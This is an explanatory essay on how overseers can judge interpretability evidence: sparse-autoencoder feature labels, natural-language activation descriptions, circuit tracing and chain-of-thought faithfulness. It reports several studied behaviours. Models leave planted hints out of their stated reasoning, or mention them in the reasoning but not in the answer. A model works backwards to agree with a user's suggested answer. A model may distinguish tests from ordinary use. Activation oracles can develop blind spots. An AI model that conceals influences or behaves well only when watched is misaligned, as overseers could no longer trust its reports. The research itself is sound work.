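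The label also does not show that the model is deceiving anyone, since the feature might activate while the model summarises a spy novel. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside a network and for the property of the input that the pattern represents. A pattern that represents deception in what the model reads may play no part when the model itself misleads a user.

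The usual scores would reveal little about the missed cases. Suppose a tester who recognises deception perfectly uses the label to predict which tokens the feature fires on. Given 50 firing tokens and 50 random silent ones, the tester would pick about 15 of the firing tokens and almost certainly none of the silent ones. A common score is the chance that the tester ranks a firing token above a silent one, counting ties as half, and here it would be about 0.65. The score would be the same if the feature had missed no cases because the million tokens contained only the 300 it caught. The harder test, which uses silent tokens from similar texts, is more informative. If 20 of 50 such tokens concerned deception, the score would fall to 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

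The penalty on activity can cause low recall. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes how a general "math" feature can fail to fire when a more specific "algebra" feature does, because activating both would incur a larger penalty. A "deception" feature might fail to fire on phishing emails if another feature covers them. An auditor can check for this by collecting texts about deception from other sources and counting how many make the feature fire. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) matches labels to features by a score that combines precision and recall, so a feature with low precision or low recall gets a low score.

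### Labels that fit the examples too easily

The texts that activate a unit most strongly can also suggest different labels depending on which dataset researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual units in BERT, an early Google language model. Among sentences from the question website Quora, those that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia sentences, the same unit seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that began with a date, and on novels it seemed to respond to something else.

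Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a unit, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Sets chosen using random directions in the network's activity, instead of real units, had patterns about as often (82%).

Part of the explanation is that sentences from one collection lie close together in the network's activity, and neighbouring sentences tend to be alike. So the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common, whether or not that direction represents anything in the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every label on several collections. A bank that gets a feature labelled "financial hardship" from a supplier should test the label on letters from its own customers.

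Sparse autoencoders, a later method, were meant to find cleaner features than single units. Heap and colleagues tested them much as Adebayo's team had tested heat maps, by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. They trained autoencoders on language models of several sizes and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. In many cases, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider for small models. As a control, they gave each token in a trained network a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

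The labels may still have been true, because even a random network can preserve some of the structure of language. Features of the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A random network could have a feature that fires on the word "fraud" and deserves that label, but the network would have learned nothing about fraud. An overseer should therefore check whether a "deception" feature also fires on lies described in other words.

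Korznikov and colleagues made the autoencoder partly random, rather than the network. They let each feature's direction move only a limited distance from a random starting point. The labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for features from fully trained autoencoders. In another experiment, they built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four kinds of autoencoder they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. The features they found were mostly common, which is worrying for oversight because the behaviour an overseer most wants to catch is often rare.

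An average score can also hide bad labels. Suppose 99,000 features each fire on one specific pair of words and score 1, while another 1,000 that nobody can interpret score 0. The average is 0.99, although the uninterpretable features may be the ones an overseer encounters most often. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to features that fire more often.

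Even a good label may not pick out one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses labels that people had written for an earlier project and finds that 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. On average, someone who read a label would be as unsure which feature it referred to as if they were choosing among about seven equally likely ones. Some of these features were in different layers, so sharing a label was not necessarily a mistake. But an engineer who switched off one feature labelled "deception" might leave several others with that label active.

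Some researchers conclude from this that they have not yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single true set of features. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, and they think the better division is whichever best supports the researcher's purpose. Elgin would probably agree, since she allows physicists to accept two incompatible models of the atomic nucleus. This view addresses the worry about splitting, but not the result of the experiment with artificial activity, because Korznikov and colleagues had made the features themselves and knew which ones were missing.

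### Whether labelled features are useful

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether features could help detect when someone was asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. They used one set of requests for training and a different set for testing. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous passage in capital letters.

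The competing method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the layer's activity that researchers fit to labelled examples. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on the new requests, scoring above 0.999 out of 1. The best single feature did worse. Combinations of about 20 features did well on requests like those in the training set but worse than the probe on new ones. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match the benefits autoencoders had seemed to offer in several tasks.

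These results count against treating a set of labelled features as a complete list of what a model represents. The probe found information about harmful intent in the layer's activity, but no single feature captured it well. An overseer who found no suitable label would have been wrong to conclude that the model lacked this information.

One reader replied to Smith and colleagues that the test was unfair because the model may have its own concept, close to harmful intent but slightly different. A probe trained on people's judgements will find the human concept, but the model's own concept may better predict what it will do. The reader suggested testing whether features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. The objection is good if the aim is to understand the model, but a company that only wants to block harmful requests should still use the probe.

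A probe also requires someone to know what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. For example, when Smith and colleagues examined the features that best separated their harmful and harmless requests, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking at punctuation. They fixed the problem before comparing the methods, and the fix may have helped the probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also discover such flaws.

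Other defenders of features point to experiments in which researchers change a feature and observe what the model does. Such experiments can reveal wrong labels that tests of prediction miss. If a feature responds to quotation marks, which are common in stories about liars, the label "deception" may still predict its activity quite well. Suppressing the feature would change the model's punctuation but not its treatment of lies.

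Sam Marks of Anthropic described one use of this method in a reply to Smith and colleagues. A classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies was relying on their gender. Marks and colleagues removed the features related to gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from occupation. Marks later conceded that the task was easier than expected, since deleting certain tokens also worked well. *Steering LLMs?* presents more general evidence that well-chosen features can change a model's behaviour more effectively than simple alternatives.

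Changing a model's behaviour by changing a feature shows that the feature affects the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the parts into which the network's computation is divided. When Korznikov and colleagues tested how precisely features could be used to edit a model's stored knowledge, their partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Whether features match the network's own parts may not matter to an engineer who wants to stop one behaviour, but it matters more to an auditor who wants to know what else the feature does.

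### Descriptions in free text

A label has to cover everything a feature does. Newer methods instead describe the network's activity at one moment, so they don't depend on a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two modified copies of the language model. One, the verbalizer, turns the activity at a token into a few short passages of English. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the original activity from the English alone.

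The researchers first train the two copies on text summaries written by another model. They then train the copies together, rewarding the verbalizer more the closer the reconstruction is to the original. A penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's initial writing style keeps the descriptions readable, because otherwise the two copies could succeed by using a code that people couldn't read. The finished versions recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activity of three Claude models.

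These descriptions have led to at least one discovery that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker well before it began to answer. The researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English, with their answers left in the original language.

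The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean history mentioned a historical source that wasn't in the text. Statements about general themes were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important conclusions in other ways.

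Šekrst and Geld's more basic objection is that a description can identify a pattern of activity without explaining what it does. They imagine a description that first names some words that trigger the pattern, such as "sorry", and then gives its purpose as breaking bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. The second part, which is the one an overseer cares about, could then be false without lowering the score.

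Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false statements on a related subject also did more harm than deleting false statements on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is to be expected if the method rewards closeness to the right subject rather than truth. All the statements in the test were also about the text the model was reading, so the test doesn't show whether descriptions of the model's own reasoning are accurate.

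Experiments that change the activity provide better evidence. When Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead. They converted both versions into activity and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but Claude tended to give even ones because its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change may simply have acted like a new instruction.

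The same disagreement arises over whether Claude knows when someone is testing it. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 sets the model itself never brought it up. When the researchers made test questions more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often or just as often as before. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it might be a response to artificial-looking questions rather than a belief about being tested. An overseer cannot yet tell from the descriptions whether Claude behaves well only because it thinks someone is watching.

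A correct description may also tell an overseer nothing new. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that seeing a model's activity gives an overseer an advantage over reading only the transcript when the activity contains information that the transcript doesn't. Since the verbalizer starts as a copy of the monitored model's base, it may guess correctly from what both models already know, without reading the information from the activity.

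*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles, which are models that answer an overseer's questions about another model's activity, such as whether it contains information about a secret instruction. The wording of a question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models of this kind, rewording a question changed the scores by as much as ten percentage points. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that further training can also give oracles blind spots for particular concepts, so they may fail to report a concept that is present in the activity. Before relying on a negative answer about deception, an overseer should test the oracle on cases where deception is known to be present.

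## Whether the parts of a circuit explanation hold together

A circuit explanation tries to show what the model does with a feature, which even an accurate label leaves out. Of the explanations overseers receive, circuits come closest to the linked body of commitments Elgin describes, because evidence against one part of a circuit often counts against neighbouring parts too. But a novel such as *Middlemarch* is also coherent, so coherence alone doesn't show that a circuit explanation is accurate. An overseer also has to ask what connects the explanation to what happens in the network.

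### Changing the activity inside a network

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the methods for studying circuits into observation and intervention. In observation, researchers record the network's activity without changing it. To intervene, they replace one component's activity, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see whether the output changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average activity, or its activity on a different input.

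Suppose a unit in the bank's network is active whenever an applicant lives in a certain district. This shows that the network encodes the district, but not that it uses this information. To find out, an engineer can run a refused application from the district while setting the unit to the activity it has for an applicant from elsewhere. If the refusal turns into an approval, the unit affected the decision. If the decision stays the same, later layers may not use the unit's output, or another unit may have the same effect.

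Researchers can test a whole circuit by removing it, which should destroy the behaviour, and by removing everything else, which should leave the behaviour intact.

### A network that adds on a circle

One of the best-understood networks only adds numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so its answer to 100 + 50 is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and then worked out how it added the rest. At first the network only memorised its training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

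According to Nanda and colleagues, the network treats each number as a position on a circle, as a clock does with the hours. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds round the circle. The network then combines the two positions using the school formulas

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

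sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. The formulas turn these into 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is where 2 is on the clock. This is correct, since 9 + 5 = 14, which is 2 on a 12-hour clock.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score based on cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. At frequency k = 1, the next number would score 0.998, almost as high. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

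Nanda and colleagues found traces of this procedure throughout the network. Only six frequencies were strong in the table that converts each number into activity, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the last hidden layer to the answers consisted almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at those five frequencies. The quantities computed with these weights from the layer's activity closely matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained 93% to 98% of their variation. For 433 of the layer's 512 units, a single-frequency formula explained more than 85% of the variation.

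The researchers then removed parts of the network's computation and measured its loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten sine and cosine patterns from the last hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 that a network would have if it gave all 113 answers the same probability.

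These results support one another much as the students' reports about the Latin book did. If the waves in the number table had been merely a by-product of training, removing them would have done no harm. The explanation also helped the team work out when the network learned to add. They tracked how well it would do using only the five frequencies, and how badly it would do without them. The circuit formed between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while the network was still getting most new pairs wrong. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. From the test results alone, an engineer would have thought that the network was learning nothing during those 8,000 passes.

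The account is not quite complete, since 79 units fitted it less well. It also took extensive manual work on a network with one layer and one task.

### Similar networks that add differently

Someone who had mastered this explanation might expect similar networks to add in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to a network's design could lead it to learn a different algorithm. The procedure that Nanda's team had described, which the paper calls the Clock, requires the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). A transformer can do this through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that every position counted equally, the networks instead learned an algorithm that the paper calls the Pizza.

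A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, so the network can still compute the answer. But the closer the average is to the centre, the harder it is to tell which line it is on. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the exact centre. A network with only this circle could not distinguish their sums, 12 and 10. The Clock's score for a candidate c is cos(w(a+b−c)), and the Pizza's is the same score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks as the points for a and b move apart on the circle.

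Clock and Pizza networks can both reach perfect accuracy because they combine several circles, so an overseer could not tell them apart by checking their answers. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained about 75%. An auditor who knew only about the Clock might have taken 75% for a decent fit with some noise. The restricted network's accuracy also fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. Many networks may have used neither algorithm, since only about a third of the one-layer networks met the team's test for arranging numbers in circles.

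Later research has revised this account. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one more abstract algorithm. Programmers likewise count two programs as the same search algorithm even if one stores its data in a list and the other in a queue. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks' shared algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In the networks' approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in all the groups.

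In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They examined two networks that Zhong's team had published, supposedly one of each kind. In both, the activity entering the units of one frequency formed a flat disc, the shape that averaging two points on a circle produces.

Their conclusion may be too strong for the network Nanda and colleagues studied. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, cos(w(a+b)) would explain only 8/π², or about 81%, of the variation in the quantity that the final weights read. They measured 93% to 98% in theirs. Perhaps this network first averages the points and later corrects for the distance between them.

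The researchers disagree about how the network combines the two numbers but agree about much of the rest. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The dispute resembles Kepler's correction of Copernicus. On Elgin's account, people who accepted the Clock could likewise have understood a good deal about these networks, even if the Clock turns out to be wrong.

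Knowing how networks add also helped researchers understand how they multiply. Networks that multiply modulo 113 had seemed much harder to interpret because they appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to a method of analysis that suits addition but not multiplication. Writing numbers as powers turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers arrange the numbers by their exponents, a few frequencies stand out, as they do for addition, and the network turns out to add exponents on a circle. An overseer who had seen only the earlier analysis, in which people used categories unsuited to multiplication, might have wrongly concluded that the network had no intelligible algorithm.

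### Tracing a language model's steps

Nobody can yet analyse a large language model this thoroughly. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method that replaces parts of the model with parts that are easier to read. In most layers of a transformer, attention moves information from one token to another, and a block of ordinary units then processes the information at each token.

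The team trained a large set of features to imitate these blocks. As in a sparse autoencoder, most features are inactive at any moment, but these features also replace a step of the computation. Each one takes the activity at one layer as input and helps predict the output of the blocks in that layer and later ones. The result is a replacement model, which imitates the original's internal workings as well as its answers. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.

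For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it included only prompts on which the original was right but had less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original this often is not a reliable guide to how the original works.

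When the researchers study a single prompt, they therefore adjust the replacement model to fit it. They copy the original model's attention patterns and add error terms for the difference between each block's true output and what the features supply. If the true output is 10 and the features supply 8, for example, the error term is 2. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee it for any set of features.

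The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a circuit diagram for one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from times the weight of the connection. If a feature receives one arrow from a feature with activity 4 through a connection of weight 0.5, and another from a feature with activity 2 through a connection of weight −0.5, its total input is 2 − 1 = 1.

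The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program prunes it, keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. People then sort the remaining features into labelled groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues give graphs a completeness score, which is higher when more of the important input comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, while one with 27 nodes, few enough for a busy overseer to study, scored 0.58.

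The method copies the attention patterns, so it cannot explain them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features active just after the letter B in the question, but it did not show how the model determined that 1945 was right. The team found that this gap made their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

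Error terms can also hide the source of a model's behavior. When someone asked for password-stealing software in garbled spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They note that the features are likely to work poorly on such unusual text. This is a problem for overseers, who often need an explanation most when a model has met something unusual.

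### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The method worked better on a geography question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. Haiku might have followed the same two steps, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

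Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model reached "Austin" by two routes at once. In the first route on their graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" strengthened others that prompt the model to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together strengthened the features for saying "Austin". The second route was a shortcut that skipped Texas.

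The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the activity of these groups of features in Haiku itself. They chose and labeled the groups before they saw the results.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened and "say a capital" hardly changed; the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened and "Texas" hardly changed |
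| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gave answers that were not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The team found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping these features in for the Texas ones is the most convincing of these tests, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the model then answers "Sacramento".

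The tests still leave some doubt about how the model normally answers the question. The researchers suppressed groups of features by pushing their activity below zero, and some swaps involving places that are not American states needed an especially strong push. Such tests show how the Texas features can affect the answer, but not how much the original answer depended on those features and how much on the shortcut.

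Some of the agreement between graph and model is also automatic. The method holds activity fixed before a certain layer, so the direct effects on features up to that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more generally by comparing the influence that graphs attributed to one feature over another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two orderings. When they changed the activity in a layer, the replacement model predicted the effects on the next few layers reasonably well, but its errors grew with each layer after that. A graph may therefore show the general route to an answer correctly but get many of the steps wrong.

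Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even those captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. At that rate, an auditor with eight puzzling outputs to explain could expect useful graphs for two of them, with a 10% chance of getting none. The auditor may do worse than this, because researchers can choose their prompts, while an auditor has to explain the outputs that caused trouble.

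A good graph gives an overseer deep but narrow understanding. Someone who has studied the Dallas case can predict what the model will do if the prompt mentions Oakland or if an engineer suppresses the Texas features, but they have learned nothing about how the model answers medical questions.

Outsiders can now make such graphs themselves for models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for this, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library for finding circuits and intervening on them. Its developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. An auditor of an open model can therefore run new interventions instead of relying on the supplier's diagram. If the weights are secret, the auditor needs access from the developer.

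### When rival explanations matter

Different replacement models can produce different graphs for the same prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". When each feature could affect only its own layer, the graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. When features could affect later layers directly, the graph reduced all of these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits it.

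An overseer could use each of these two graphs within limits, as physicists do with their two models of the atomic nucleus. Either graph is enough to show whether the model connected Copenhagen with Denmark. But a developer who wants to break that connection at a particular layer can't use them interchangeably, because they differ on what happens there.

Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that many incompatible circuits passed the same tests for one small network. Suppose two units in the bank's network, u and v, are both active whenever an applicant has high debts, and the network refuses the loan if either is active. A researcher who keeps u and switches off v finds that every decision stays the same, and concludes that the network uses u to refuse loans. Another researcher keeps v, switches off u, and concludes that the network uses v. If a network had ten steps and two interchangeable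 units for each, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different circuits would pass this test.

This disagreement is harmless for a loan officer who only wants to know whether high debts lead to refusal, but it matters to a developer who wants the network to stop considering debts. Removing u alone would change nothing, and the developer might wrongly conclude that debts had never mattered.

Now suppose that v is also active for everyone from one district, and that every applicant from there in the bank's records happens to have high debts. Both circuits still reproduce all the past decisions. But for a low-debt applicant from that district, the circuit through u would give an approval and the circuit through v a refusal. Nobody can tell from the records which circuit is right, and a regulator looking for discrimination would need to know.

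Williams and colleagues judge ways of dividing up a network by their usefulness, and compare these divisions to the levels at which biologists study life, from molecules to ecosystems. By this standard, people can keep both a broad description of how networks add and a detailed account of one network's units. The bank's two circuits, however, make opposite predictions about the same applicant, and only one of the predictions can be right.

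Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed in 2025 that researchers compare explanations by their explanatory virtues, the qualities that philosophers look for in a good theory, such as simplicity. These virtues can help people decide which explanation to test first. The explanation from McCracken's team, for instance, has the virtue of covering several network designs with one algorithm. But choosing an explanation for its simplicity alone is risky. Most people would find the Clock simpler than the Pizza, and would therefore have chosen the wrong explanation for the networks with fixed attention.

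In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that explanations produced by AI interpretability methods should make predictions that rival explanations do not. Otherwise they may be no better than the "just so stories" that some biologists made up to explain animals' features. Their example is scurvy. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured it, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed without explanation. Boiled juice and West Indian limes often did not work, which counted against the idea that any citrus juice would do. The discovery of vitamin C explained why some juice cured scurvy and some did not.

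To make the requirement precise, Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a result E. Leaving out the background evidence, it is

[P(H given E) − P(H given not E)] / [P(H given E) + P(H given not E)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the result makes the hypothesis more probable, and zero if the result makes no difference.

The Dallas case illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming for simplicity that the model uses only one route. Suppose that at first the route through Texas and the memorised link are equally likely. Swapping in California has a 90% chance of producing "Sacramento" if the model goes through Texas, and a 5% chance if it has memorised the link. Getting "Sacramento" then raises the probability of the Texas route from 50% to about 95%, while any other answer would have lowered it to about 10%. The measure is (0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95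 + 0.10), or about 0.8.

The model's original answer, "Austin", scores zero, because both explanations predict it equally well. In general, an overseer cannot choose between two circuits by collecting more outputs that both predict.

Boge and Mosig also want evidence from outside the data used to build and test the model. The bank's auditor needs such evidence because no past applicant from the district had low debts. The auditor can invent such an applicant, submit the application and see whether the network refuses it. If it does, the auditor can switch off v and run the application again. An approval would show that v was responsible for the refusal.

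## When the model explains itself

An overseer can ask a language model how it reached its answer instead of tracing a circuit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes researchers doing both. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9.

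The researchers' attribution graph showed a different process. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The model combined these results to get 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The model's reply is a good justification of the answer, since anyone can use it to check the sum. It fails as an account of the process because the graph contains no step in which the model carries a 1. The reply is still easy to trust because its steps fit together, most people learned the method at school, and it gives the right answer. It even lets an overseer predict that the model will answer 85 to 47 + 38.

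The difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to change how the model adds. Suppose the engineer replaced the features for last digits 6 and 9 with those for 1 and 2, and left the estimate of 92 unchanged. If the model added by carrying, it would get 3 in the ones column with nothing to carry, so it would answer 83. If it used two separate paths, it would answer 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3.

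Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its own way. If so, its reply is coherent because those explanations are, and by Elgin's test that coherence gives an overseer no reason to think that the network carried a digit.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Haiku gave its account after it answered. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This text could be a better guide to how the model reaches its answer, because the model can use what it has already written when it answers.

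Sometimes Claude's explanation is a better guide. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude computing the root as its written reasoning described. But another problem required five times the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not work out directly, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4, but the cosine is about 0.76. According to the graph, Claude had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to find the cosine it needed. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's reasoning arrived at those instead.

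Researchers need hours to read such a graph even for a short prompt, so they usually test a model's written reasoning without examining its internals. They add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, and when it does, they check whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test from 2023, in which Turpin and others arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on to choose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They wrote detailed justifications of the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

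Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. Barez and colleagues report that when the hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an overseer shouldn't take detail as a sign of candour.

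Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a recent DeepSeek model. Size did not predict it. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

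| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were least likely to disclose the influence of social pressure. This is a concern for a bank, because a loan file is more likely to contain a manager's opinion than a stolen answer key.

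The exact rates depend on the judge. Young's main judge, another language model, put DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second judging method gave one of the Qwen models 98.9% instead of 68.3%. Others have warned that tests with planted hints can overstate unfaithfulness. But a model that mentions the hint may still leave out something else that mattered.

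Suppose a hint changes a model's answer in 30% of cases, and the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If it mentions 70% of the hints that changed its answer, then an answer whose reasoning mentions no hint still has an 11% chance of having been changed by one. If it mentions only 25%, the chance is 24%, which is close to the original 30%, so the overseer learns little from the omission.

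Which text the overseer reads also matters. The models in Young's study produced a long reasoning text and then a shorter answer for the user. A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognised, which may be too strong, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, a loan officer who saw only the answers would miss most mentions of the hint.

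Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful account. Each step must affect what follows, and the conclusion must depend on the steps. The account must include every critical cause, and its reasoning must be correct by the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law. Following Fleisher, they would accept an idealised model of the causes rather than a record of every computation. The condition about correct reasoning seems out of place, since an overseer looking for faults needs an accurate account of bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues themselves say that this condition is not strict.

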